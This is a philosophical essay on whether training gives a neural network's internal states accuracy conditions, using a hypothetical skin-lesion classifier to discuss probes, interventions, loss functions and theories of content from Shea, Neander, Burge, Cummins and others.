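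Suppose a state is active exactly when there is a ruler in the picture. It helps the network somewhat, since 920 correct answers is better than the 900 it would get by calling everything benign. But it helps only because rulers accompany lesions labelled malignant, so its correlation with rulers plays a mediated role. On Shea's condition, the state could therefore be about malignancy, and it would then be inaccurate when a ruler appears beside a benign mole, even though it was responding to rulers as usual.

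This conclusion could change if the ruler state were one step in a longer process. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a network model from 1992, and supposes it has been trained to sort objects into two boxes by category. Its input units respond to features such as brightness and size, each hidden unit responds to one particular object, and the output units select a box. A hidden unit therefore correlates with both an object and that object's category. The test cannot separate these, because mistaking one member of a category for another does not harm the sorting. Shea chooses the individual object, because an algorithm that goes from features to object to category explains how the network sorts. Treating the hidden units as representing categories would leave out the middle step.

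By the same reasoning, an early state in the hospital's network could represent ragged borders while a later state, M, represents malignancy. But this seems to conflict with the demand for a direct explanation, since detecting ragged borders helps only because they are a sign of malignancy. Shea replies that an explanatory algorithm usually needs different contents at different stages, with each state tracking its own condition. That is plausible for ALCOVE, whose steps are easy to describe. In a network with a hundred layers, it may be much harder to say which algorithm best explains the network's success, and the content of every internal state depends on which algorithm that is. Shea takes facts about causal explanation to be objective, but concedes that if they depended on our interests, contents would too.

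### What produces a state and what uses it

Theories of content disagree about the ruler state as they do about the toad. On Neander's theory, a state's content depends on what the mechanism that produces it is sensitive to, so the ruler state would be about rulers. On Millikan's theory, content depends on the condition that must hold for the systems that use the state, called its consumers, to do their job in the normal way. Later layers use the ruler state to raise the output, and this helps only if the label is malignant, so the state would be about malignancy or a malignant verdict.

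Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts information principles, which concern what lies upstream of a state, with use principles, which concern what lies downstream. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves several contents possible, and theories increasingly combine the two. The arithmetic of training gives some support for combining them. The change a photograph makes to each of A's input weights is proportional both to the input on that weight, which comes from upstream, and to A's weight to the output, which lies downstream. If either is zero, that photograph leaves the input weight unchanged.

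Neither consumer theories nor producer theories extend easily to a deep network. Each layer consumes the states of the layer before it, but the loss scores only the last layer's output. If we judge every consumer by whether that output fits the label, a state that responds to a faint edge in one corner has the same content as M, malignancy. Shea avoids this by giving consumers no special role and basing content on how all the parts work together. Producer theories face the opposite difficulty, because a state in the tenth layer is sensitive to the ninth, the ninth to the eighth, and so on back to the pixels. We therefore need a reason to say that the state represents a ragged border or a ruler rather than the pixels or an earlier layer.

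### Information, use and possible error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into experiments that researchers can run on language models. Her approach is compatible with theories of either kind. She proposes that a pattern of internal activity represents a property when it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
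- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a particular state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

To test whether a network's internal states carry information about a property, a researcher trains a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from those states. If the probe predicts well on states outside its training data, the states carry the information.

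To test whether a model uses the information in a state, the researcher removes that information and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is continuing a sentence that begins "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If a state carries the subject's number and the model uses it, removing that information should move the probabilities towards 50 per cent each. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the researcher has changed information about tense, not number. Harding therefore requires the intervention to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged.

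Her example of the third is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the relevant state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other information unchanged. If the model then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, this supports the diagnosis of misrepresentation.

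The third test presupposes a standard, because the researcher needs to know both the true value of the property and which outputs count as better. For example, the dermatologist called the patient's mole malignant, but the biopsy showed it to be benign. Suppose that switching M off lowers the network's output from 0.9 to 0.1. The output has improved when measured against the biopsy, so M was misrepresenting by that standard, but it has got worse when measured against the dermatologist's verdict. Harding stipulates the task and says she does so to avoid the question of how a model's states come to be about the world. We can therefore use her criteria to test a proposed content once we have a standard for the output, but not to show that training supplied the standard.

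Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the third. For him it is enough that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can use this information, that using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that correct representation does not by itself explain success, or misrepresentation failure. Someone who has a good map of Toronto with its compass rose reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them.

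These examples show that we cannot infer accuracy from success, but not that representations could exist without accuracy conditions. The second map is wrong about the side streets even if no one ever drives down them. Yetman's other objection, that Harding ties representation too closely to a single task, is stronger. A map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city. Similarly, a state that represents something should help explain performance on more than one task.

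### The same-shape task and preferred algorithms

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an account of what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. In its main example, a subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both pairs. The correct answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces. It is also yes for a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown, because the objects differ within each pair. For two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown, the correct answer is no.

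A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, B₂ is 1 if the faces match, and the answer is yes if B₁ equals B₂. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can pair its variables with aspects of the network's activity so that intervening on a variable and intervening on its counterpart have matching effects. For instance, if B₁ is 1 and we set B₂ to 0, the algorithm answers no. So if the shapes match and we put the part of the network paired with B₂ into the state it normally has when the faces don't match, the network should also answer no.

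The part of a network that corresponds to a variable can consist of several units. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which one unit calculates the first input minus the second, another calculates the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the units have the values 1 and 0, and if the inputs are equal, both units are 0. The inputs are therefore the same exactly when the two units are equal. In networks trained on the task, researchers found no group of units that matched B₁ or B₂ directly. They did find a match after a rotation, which replaces the activity of single units with weighted mixtures of the activity of several.

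If we assume that the inputs already represent faces, B₂'s causal role gives it the content "the two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the matching part of the network inherits this content. They then consider a network that fits the algorithm except for one pair of faces, which differ but put the network into its usual state for sameness, so that its answer is wrong. This state misrepresents the faces if the network is carrying out the original algorithm. But a more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that one pair, fits the network perfectly. If the network is carrying out that algorithm, the state means "the same, or this particular pair" and is accurate. This is the disjunction problem again, so the state can be wrong only if there is a reason to prefer the simpler, less exact algorithm.

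One reason Geiger and colleagues offer is that a larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simple algorithm an ideal that the network is moving towards. Training fits this description, because if the awkward pair is among the training examples, the loss on it is high and the program pushes the weights away from the exception. The network follows the complicated algorithm while the labels push it towards the simple one. This seems to me the most promising way for training to make an internal state wrong, although it requires the labels to favour one algorithm for reaching the answer over its rivals.

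Labels alone do not determine which intermediate variables a network computes. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that gives the right answer to every case but, unlike the first, has no variable for whether the faces match. It calculates whether the shapes match, and it calculates the final answer from all four inputs at once. Both circuits would have the same loss. We can still recover the missing variable from the other two, because if the shapes match and the answer is no, the faces must differ. If we allow complicated enough pairings between an algorithm's variables and a network's states, we could therefore credit the second circuit with the first circuit's algorithm. A theorem published in 2025 shows that, with no limit on the pairings and under mild assumptions, any network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for that task that is small enough to fit.

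Geiger and colleagues accept this result for their minimal notion of carrying out an algorithm, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. They hold that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new cases. If a child succeeds with faces but fails when the second pair consists of arrows, then whatever state corresponds to B₂ represents at most sameness within a limited range. They conclude that causal role is not enough when explanations have to cover new cases and further learning, and that understanding how the system learns is then essential.

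### Probes, interventions and training history

A probe shows that a researcher can decode a property from a state, but not that the network uses the property or that training kept the state because it carries the property. The researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, and the probe's success depends on correlations that may have made no difference to the network's loss. Suppose one clinic's camera gives its photographs a bluish tint, and a unit in the hospital's network happens to respond to blue. A probe could identify the clinic from that unit. But if the unit's connections to later layers had zero weight throughout training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights leading into the unit would also have been zero, so training would have had no part in making it respond to blue.

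Interventions rule out this kind of case by showing that changing the state changes the output. Chalmers notes that they strengthen the evidence that a probe has found something the system represents, as in experiments on a network trained on the board game Othello. But they do not settle what the state represents. In 2024 work that he discusses, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity using a few active units out of millions. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, Claude talked constantly about the bridge. The unit can also respond to other bridges, and the amplification does not settle whether those responses are errors about the Golden Gate Bridge or accurate responses to something broader.

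The unit also exists because of the autoencoder's training, which rewarded it for reproducing Claude's activity with few active units, whereas Claude's training concerned text. It therefore takes a further argument to show that Claude's training kept the corresponding pattern because it carried information about a bridge. The results also depend on the experimenters' settings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe how different settings split the same activity into more or fewer features, and argue that researchers should not assume there is a single true division.

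According to Williams and colleagues, interpretability researchers often infer what an internal component does by removing it, amplifying it, or replacing its activity with activity from another input, and then observing the output. They list a state's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other internal states as possible determinants of its content, and treat the choice between them as open. The common experiments measure how a state in the finished network relates to inputs, outputs and other states, but not why training produced it. Every probe and intervention would therefore give the same result on the trained network as on the accidental network, whose weights match by chance. Yet if functions depend on history, only the trained network's states have accuracy conditions.

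When we know that a network was trained, evidence that it uses information about X makes it more likely that training kept a state for carrying that information. But the inference can fail. Training might have kept the ruler state because rulers went with malignant labels, yet a researcher who tests it only on photographs without rulers might find that it responds weakly to some other sign of malignancy, and could wrongly infer that training kept it for carrying information about that sign. A more direct test would use copies of the network saved at intervals during training to check whether the state's correlation with X was lowering the loss while the weights behind the state were growing. Another would retrain the network on photographs in which X no longer goes with the label and check whether such a state still develops. Geiger and colleagues cite related work suggesting that networks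 begin to generalise as algorithmic structure gradually replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. That evidence concerns when a structure appears, and a further comparison would be needed to show which of the structure's correlations training was responding to.

A network may learn in several stages. Harding points out that language models are usually pre-trained and then tuned further with a different objective, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which changes no weights, can stabilise a function. The hospital may have started with a network someone else had trained on everyday photographs. M might then have begun as a state that distinguished rough surfaces from smooth ones, because this helped the network tell tree bark from leather. The dermatologists' labels might later have strengthened M's effect on the output. If so, M resembles the state in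 Dretske's rat, which learning recruited for a new function. M's activity for the patient's mole could then be accurate about texture, judged by the first training, and inaccurate about malignancy, judged by the second.

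## Low loss and accuracy

Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, but a low loss does not imply that the network is accurate, or that the states that helped lower the loss were accurate. Even the output, the one part of the network that the loss scores, can be inaccurate when the loss is low.

### What cross-entropy rewards

Engineers call the hospital's logarithmic loss cross-entropy. Suppose the training collection contains 100 photographs so alike that the network gives them all the same output, *q*. The dermatologists, who also knew the patients' histories, labelled 70 of them malignant and 30 benign. Each malignant label costs −ln *q* and each benign one −ln(1 − *q*), so the average loss is

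*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest where its rate of change with *q* is zero:

−0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*) = 0

This gives 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.3*q*, so *q* = 0.7. The average loss at this output is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61. An output of 0.5 would give 0.69, and 0.99 would give 1.39. The same steps show that the best output for any proportion *p* is *p*.

As long as the network cannot tell the 100 photographs apart, 0.61 is the lowest loss it can reach on them. Any other output adds an excess to that figure:

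*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive when they differ. An output of 0.9 for these photographs gives an excess of about 0.15 and a total loss of 0.76.

The output of 0.7 can now be judged by two standards. By the label standard, an output is accurate to the extent that it matches the label of the photograph being classified. By the frequency standard, it is accurate if it equals the proportion of such photographs labelled malignant. The two standards give different results for the 30 benign photographs. For each of them, an output of 0.7 is closer to the wrong label and has a loss of 1.20, but it equals the frequency exactly.

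Both standards have some basis in the training arithmetic. At an output of 0.7, each of the 70 malignant photographs still pushes the output up in proportion to 0.3, and each of the 30 benign ones pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. The pushes total 21 in each direction, so the weights don't change. The output differs from the label on every photograph, but no change to it would lower the loss over the whole set.

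Balduzzi defines the objective as the average loss over the whole distribution that supplies the examples, which suggests the frequency standard. He adds that a model trained with a logarithmic loss to assign probabilities to data can count as representing the distribution of those data. Internal state M in the hospital's model might then mean that 63 per cent of photographs like this one carry the label malignant. M would be wrong if the true figure were 20 per cent, but a biopsy on one patient could not show this, because a 63 per cent frequency is compatible with many benign moles.

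The frequency standard is also easy to meet. A network that gave 0.10 for each of the hospital's 1,000 photographs would match the frequency exactly, since 100 of them are labelled malignant, and its average loss would be 0.33. A network that uses M to give 0.63 to 146 photographs and about 0.01 to the other 854 also matches the frequency in each group, but its average loss is 0.14. Among networks that match the frequencies, the loss is therefore lower for those that better separate malignant cases from the rest, and a network that separated them all would meet the label standard.

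Low loss on the training examples may be no sign of accuracy by either standard. Suppose a larger network tells the 100 similar photographs apart by specks of dust and memorises their labels. It outputs 0.99 for the malignant ones and 0.01 for the benign ones, so its loss on them falls to 0.01. On fresh photographs of the same kind, the dust is unrelated to the diagnosis. If the network gives 0.99 to a random 70 per cent of them and 0.01 to the rest, its average loss is 1.9, about three times what it would get by answering 0.7 every time.

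### Useful false alarms

Mistakes often differ in severity. Suppose the hospital's system flags lesions for biopsy, and a missed cancer does 10 units of harm while a false alarm does 1. If a lesion has probability *p* of being malignant, leaving it unflagged does 10*p* units of harm on average and flagging it does 1 − *p*. Flagging does less harm on average when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

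Suppose a classifier's training loss is 10 for each missed malignancy and 1 for each false alarm. For 1,000 lesions of a kind that is malignant in one case out of ten, flagging them all gives a total loss of 900, and flagging none gives 1,000. The best policy is therefore to flag them all, so nine flags in ten are false alarms even when the classifier is working exactly as trained.

Papineau's treatment of the over-cautious monkeys applies here too. He compares their alarms to sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. Flagging a malignant lesion saves 10, and flagging a benign one wastes 1. The malignant cases alone explain why the policy is worthwhile, so the flag is about malignancy and 900 of the flags are false. Shea likewise allows that learning can be tuned to produce many false positives, so that a system often misrepresents while operating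 as designed. Someone could reply that the flag means only "at least a 1 in 11 chance of malignancy", which is true of every lesion flagged and also fits the values of 10 and 1. But if Papineau is right, a flag's content is the condition under which acting on it succeeds. This counts against the reply, because a biopsy does no good to a patient who turns out not to have cancer, even if the chance of it was 1 in 11.

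Engineers can also build the costs into training, by multiplying the loss on every malignant photograph by 10. The earlier derivation then gives a best output of

*q* = 10*p* / (1 + 9*p*)

The output with the lowest loss is exactly 0.5 when *p* is 1/11 and 0.53 when *p* is 0.10. Judged as a probability, 0.53 is far too high, even though it minimizes the loss.

Whether 0.53 is an overestimate depends on what the number means. Shea discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a creature that supposedly represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and benefits. Shea replies that if the state guides only running, nothing makes it mean 20 feet, and it accurately represents the predator as 30 feet away. Similarly, 0.53 may correctly represent a 10 per cent chance on a stretched scale, since the formula gives each probability a different output.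 A second use of the number could make it an overestimate. Peacocke's creature also throws a stone, aimed at 20 feet, and the hospital would be doing something similar if it printed 0.53 on the patient's report as the chance of cancer.

### Burge's objection

Shea's reply works by letting content follow whatever benefit shaped the state. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks this is a mistake in principle. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that there is a "root mismatch" between representational error and biological failure. Biological functions concern survival and reproduction, which are practical matters, whereas "accuracy is not in itself a practical value". Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

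1. Doing something is a biological function of a state if and only if it is an effect for which selection kept the state.
2. Selection kept certain states for causing behaviour such as flight, not for representing accurately.
3. Representing accurately is therefore not a biological function of those states.

Burge describes a rabbit-like animal whose predator detector often fires when no predator is there. Each false alarm makes the animal run, and the running keeps it fit enough to escape real predators. The detector misrepresents the situation each time, but Burge sees no biological sense in which it fails.

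The same argument applies to training. M's accuracy about a lesion is a relation between M and the lesion, but one could say that training selected only for M's effect on the output. Since another unit can cancel that effect, M could even be wrong about a whole class of benign moles without raising the loss.

However, a difference between loss and biological fitness weakens the objection. Loss measures how well an output matches a label, while an animal's survival doesn't consist in a match between two things. So training does score something close to accuracy at the output. It doesn't score accuracy itself, because the program compares two numbers, and an output near 1 is accurate about a lesion only if 1 stands for malignancy.

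Objectives also commonly include terms that don't measure how well outputs match labels, such as the regulariser Balduzzi mentions, which typically penalises large weights. Suppose a single weight *v* determines the output for the 100 similar photographs through the usual S-shaped rule, and the program adds 0.05 × *v*² to the average loss. The output that minimises the objective drops from 0.70 to about 0.64. Engineers add such penalties because they often help on new cases, but here the penalty makes the best output slightly wrong about the frequency.

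In *The Function of Perception*, Graham thinks Burge relies on the principle that an effect can be a function only if it furthers fitness in itself. Graham rejects this principle because hardly any function would meet this condition. Pumping fluid does an animal no good in itself, but given the rest of the body, it explains how the animal stays alive. A polar bear's white fur matches the snow, which hides the bear and lets it catch seals. Matching the snow is a function of the fur because it helps explain how the bear catches seals. Accuracy likewise helps explain why perception is useful, and Graham suggests imagining what would happen if we removed the accuracy and left everything else intact.

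If M kept its effect on the output but occurred for 146 photographs chosen at random, about 15 of them would be labelled malignant, instead of 92. The average loss would rise from 0.14 to about 0.54, which is worse than the 0.33 of the network that always answers 0.10. M's effect on the output lowers the loss only because M correlates with the label. Training therefore favoured the effect and the correspondence together, so Burge's second premise looks too strong.

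Graham and Vicente both reply to the rabbit example that one state can have two functions. On Vicente's reading of Dretske, recruitment gives a state the functions of causing a movement and indicating a condition, and the state can perform either without the other. When M occurs for the patient's benign mole, it raises the output as training shaped it to do, but if its other function is to indicate malignancy, it fails to perform that function.

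Papineau describes a case of success by luck, in which a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Its thirst-quenching system has achieved its end, but its belief about the stream hasn't done its own job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. If a stray fault happened to cancel M for the benign mole, the correct output would be lucky in the same way, and M would still be inaccurate. But if training built a second unit that always cancels M for one sort of benign mole, the two units work as a pair, and M more plausibly represents something those moles share with cancers, such as a ragged border, in which case M would be accurate.

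Papineau also accepts that some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Most people, he supposes, have an inflated view of their own social standing, and this keeps them enterprising. He replies that such a belief also has the function of guiding action towards whatever the person wants, and that only this function fixes its content. The belief must be true to perform it, since a person who enters a popularity contest for the prize money because of an inflated view will lose. By analogy, the part of the objective that compares outputs with labels would fix content, and the penalty on large weights would not. That is a reasonable choice, but training minimizes the sum of the two parts, so training alone gives no reason to prioritize one of them. The reason has to come from an account of what representations are for.

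Burge also objects that theories based on function attribute representations to too many things, including bacteria. He reserves accuracy conditions for systems with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive the same property under very different stimulation, such as seeing a shirt as blue even as the light fades. Two replies accept something like this restriction but still appeal to functions. Schulte's *Perceptual representations* (2015) combines some of Burge's insights with a version of teleosemantics that focuses on the mechanism producing a state. De Sá Pereira's *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (2023) agrees with Burge about bacteria but not about tigers. A tiger stalking a deer keeps track of the deer's size and position as the distance and the light change. It catches a deer only about one time in five, but it would hardly catch any if it did not represent them accurately.

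Requiring constancies restricts which states can be accurate at all. A system with constancies can still succeed because its states are accurate, as the tiger does, so the requirement gives no new reason to separate accuracy from success. To qualify, the hospital's network would have to recognise a lesion under different lamps and cameras. Constancy matters more to whether the network's states are about the lesion or the image than to whether low loss can establish a standard of accuracy.

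### What a state is meant to match

The output of 0.7 could be true of a group of photographs but inaccurate about the lesion in the current one. We can describe this using the distinction Cummins (1996) draws in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* between a representation's content and its target, which is whatever the system needs to represent on a particular occasion. If I mistake a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat, the newspaper is the target and the content is "cat".

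Cummins's main example is a chess program that is considering a move and needs to represent the position that would follow. It mistakenly represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The program has represented the stalemate correctly, and its error lies in using that representation for another position. He concludes that targets and contents must be able to vary independently, since otherwise they could never fail to match.

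He also separates error from falsehood. Suppose a student learns that letters are easier to recognise in words than alone. They are also easier to recognise in pronounceable non-words, so when an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student's narrower statement is true but is the wrong answer. Similarly, an output of 0.7 on one of the 30 benign photographs could be true as a statement about photographs of that kind and still be an error if the target is this lesion's diagnosis.

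In machine learning, "target" is also a word for the label. During training, the program compares each output with a particular label, so that label is a good candidate for what the output is meant to match on that occasion. In the clinic there is no label, so the target has to come from the general function the output acquired through training.

Cummins would probably say that training can provide no more than this. He remarks that Dretske's theory, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, in effect defines a state's target and not its content. According to a summary of the book, he holds that error is possible only if content is intrinsic, meaning independent of how the system uses the representation. If so, the argument that training gives M the function of carrying information about malignancy would establish what M is supposed to match, but not what M represents.

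The independence Cummins wants may not require intrinsic content. Training on thousands of photographs gave M its job before the patient came to the hospital. The photograph the network is now processing determines which lesion M applies to. These two facts can vary independently, so M can have the content "malignant" and apply to a benign mole, even though its content comes from use.

A network's wiring may determine a representation's target, the part of the input it is about, and training does not change this. Many image networks apply the same weights to every patch of a picture. Suppose a certain pattern of activity normally occurs when a patch contains a ragged border. If it occurs in the units that receive the top-left patch, where the border is smooth, it is an error, even if the same pattern is correct in the units that receive a ragged patch at the bottom right. Training shaped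 which kind of patch produces the pattern, but the wiring determines which patch each occurrence is about. A state deep in the network has no such obvious target, because its units receive signals from the whole picture.

### Divergence within a predictive model

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, try to measure misrepresentation directly, using the same divergence that appeared as excess loss. They consider systems that learn by predicting their own input, as some neuroscientists think the brain does. Such a system has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden causes and to the input each would produce. By Bayes' rule, this model implies a probability for every hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e*, written *p*(*h*|*e*). The exact calculation is often too hard to carry out, so the system uses a quicker approximation,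 *q*(*h*), called the recognition model. Kiefer and Hohwy propose that the system misrepresents whenever

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*h*) ln(*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*|*e*))

is greater than zero, where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the hypotheses.

In their example, the recognition model assigns a higher probability to a dog being out for a walk than to its being in the pen, while the generative model, given the same evidence, does the reverse. Suppose the recognition model assigns 0.6 to the walk and 0.4 to the pen, and the generative model assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5, or about 0.38. Because both models belong to the system, the system can use a measure of this kind to learn without anyone supplying labels.

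However, the measure detects only disagreement within the system. If both models give the pen 0.8, the divergence is zero even when the dog is halfway across the park. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this and call the measure internal, or relative. They add an external measure, the divergence between *p*(*h*|*e*) and the probabilities determined by the actual causes in the environment. They argue that the internal measure is likely to track the external one over time, because the world produces the input that corrects the model.

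However, learning alters both models, so the internal divergence can also shrink because the generative model has moved towards the recognition model. In the dog example, the divergence would fall to zero if the generative model changed its figures to 0.6 and 0.4. The generative model must also predict the input, which limits this drift, but different accounts of hidden causes can sometimes predict the same input. Kiefer and Hohwy raise this point against a measure that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983, which compared only the inputs a network would generate with those it received, but they think such coincidences are negligibly rare in practice.

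A system can score zero on the external measure and still make individual mistakes. Suppose that, on evidence like tonight's, the dog is in the pen four evenings out of five, and both models give this a probability of 0.8. Both divergences are zero even on the fifth evening, when the most probable hypothesis is false. The same problem arose with the 30 benign photographs. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that likely hypotheses can turn out false, and say that what they have defined is average misrepresentation. Their definition is therefore a version of the frequency standard, applied to a whole model, and doesn't determine whether the hypothesis the system favours on a particular evening is accurate.

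Their proposal also counts some ignorance as error. A system that has never learned to distinguish dogs from sheep may explain both with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis. In poor light this hypothesis predicts as well as "sheep", but over time it predicts worse, because dogs and sheep differ in size and face shape. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that the system misrepresents the world as simpler than it is, and that ignorance and structural misrepresentation do not differ deeply. On their view, the network that answers 0.10 for every photograph would also misrepresent to some degree, because its average loss is 0.18 higher than that of the network with M. It seems more natural to say that this network knows less, since it has not mistaken any benign mole for a cancer, whereas the network with M may have done so 54 times.

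The calculation also needs hypotheses that already have contents, since the arithmetic would come out the same whatever they were about, as with the estimate of the loudspeaker's position. Kiefer and Hohwy get these contents from the way the model's internal structure resembles the causal structure of an environment, and they explicitly distinguish this from theories based on learning history. *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* separates the mathematical contents of such models from their cognitive contents, and the divergence belongs to the mathematics. *Moderate Predictive Processing* finds that the predictive framework lacks constraints strong enough to settle disputes about what its models represent.

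## Input patterns, training data or things in the world

The value of a loss or divergence does not depend on what a network's states are about. So even if training sets a standard of accuracy for those states, it may not determine whether the standard concerns the input image, the training examples or the thing in front of the camera.

Suppose that the hospital's network has an internal state, W, that becomes active for lesions more than 6 millimetres wide. A lesion's width in pixels is not enough to produce such a state, because it also depends on the camera's distance. An 8-millimetre lesion spans 80 pixels at 10 pixels per millimetre, but only 40 if the camera is twice as far away, and a 4-millimetre mole can span 80 pixels in a close-up. But many of the photographs include a ruler, and W becomes active when the dark region spans more than six of the ruler's millimetre divisions.

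W could be about the pattern of pixels now present, in which case it is accurate if the dark region spans more than six divisions. It could be about the training distribution, and accurate if most training photographs like this one showed lesions wider than 6 millimetres. Or it could be about the mole, a distal thing, and accurate if the mole itself is wider than 6 millimetres. (Where people supply labels, it could also be about what those people would say.)

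Suppose a nurse prints a paper ruler at half its proper size and lays it beside a 4-millimetre mole. The mole spans eight of the printed divisions, so W becomes active. W is accurate if it is about the pixels, or if it is about the training photographs, because those that looked like this did show wide lesions. It is inaccurate only if it is about the mole.

What W is about is separate from which property W attributes to it, as with Cummins's targets and contents. W could be about the mole whether it represents the mole as wide or as dangerous. The dispute over whether the toad's cells represent prey or a worm-like shape concerns the property, since both sides agree that the cells are about the worm.

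### The problem of distal content

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, introduces the problem with a crude theory on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause a certain state in someone's brain, but so do cow-shaped patterns on the retina, because a cow affects the brain only through such patterns. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the state would represent the cow rather than the pattern.

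Adding functions does not by itself settle whether a representation is about an input pattern or a thing in the world. Evolution favoured toads whose T5.2 cells fired in response to worms, and the cells did this by firing in response to certain arrays of light. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander accepts that when something is selected for doing one thing by doing another, it is selected for doing both. The same is true of training. The program strengthened the connections behind W because W correlated with wide lesions, and W correlated with wide lesions because it correlated with certain ratios in the image.

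Correlation favors the image over the mole as the thing represented. Once the weights are frozen, a given array of pixels always produces the same activity, whereas the activity a given mole produces varies with the lamp, the lens and the ruler. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, raise this difficulty for any theory on which a state represents the thing it depends on most strongly in a statistical sense. Cells in the brain's fusiform face area seem to represent faces, but their firing normally depends more strongly on earlier cells in the visual system, so the theory would make them represent those earlier cells. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a state might have the function of representing something further away than its best correlate, but they add that someone would still have to spell out a notion of function that picks the right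 distance.

### Many routes to one state

In 1986 Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. This counts as an error only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water. They worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that such a simple creature has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

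He then considered an animal that can detect the same thing in more than one way. Suppose that the sight of a rattlesnake and the sound of its rattle each put a kangaroo rat into state R. R isn't about the sight or the sound, because either one can produce it. The snake is what the two have in common. W would also be produced in two ways if the network used the fine lines of the skin to judge scale in photographs without a ruler.

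Dretske appeals to learning to answer the objection that R could still be about "snake-sight or snake-sound". If the rat can learn to associate snakes with a smell, and later with some other sign, there is no fixed list of stimuli for R to be about. Any content that R keeps over time must therefore be the snake.

Philosophers still dispute whether Dretske's appeal to learning works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems, and notes that Dretske himself later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement for determinate content. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. Garson defends Dretske but corrects him on one point. Dretske allowed that R might be about a list of stimuli at any one moment and about snakes over time. Garson argues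 that R is never about the list, because no mechanism in the rat has the function of producing R in response to that list. On his account, the rat has a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits.

Freezing a network's weights seems to undermine this answer. After training, the pixel arrays that activate W form a fixed set, which we could specify as "whatever makes these weights produce W". The set may be enormous, since an image consists of 150,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, but showing the network a new kind of ruler can't add to it.

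If functions come from history, however, W's function depends on how it acquired its routes. Suppose an injury leaves the rat unable to form new associations. It would be odd to conclude that R, which had been about snakes, is now about a list of sights, sounds and smells. Garson's correction implies that W is likewise not about a list of patterns, because during training the program would have recruited any pattern in the photographs that helped. Unlike the rat's learning mechanism, which is part of the rat, the training program is not part of the network the hospital uses. Someone who thinks that a system's contents must come from its own capacities can therefore accept Dretske's answer for rats and reject it for frozen networks. But the view that past training can set a lasting standard gives no reason to treat the two differently.

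It is harder to say what the recruited patterns have in common. The rat learns new signs of snakes because snakes harm rats, whereas the training program recruits any pattern that lowers the loss. The patterns therefore need only correlate with the target in the loss formula, and the width of the lesion is one of many things that correlate with a malignant label. Recruitment gives us a reason to deny that W represents any one arrangement of pixels, but how far beyond the image its content extends depends on where the feedback comes from.

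### Means and ends

Neander's solution applies to innate perception as well as to learning. The toad's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to worms, not the other way around. She takes the content to be the end in this means-end relation, which here is the worm. She also states the asymmetry in terms of causal information, which effects carry about their causes. The pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not the reverse.

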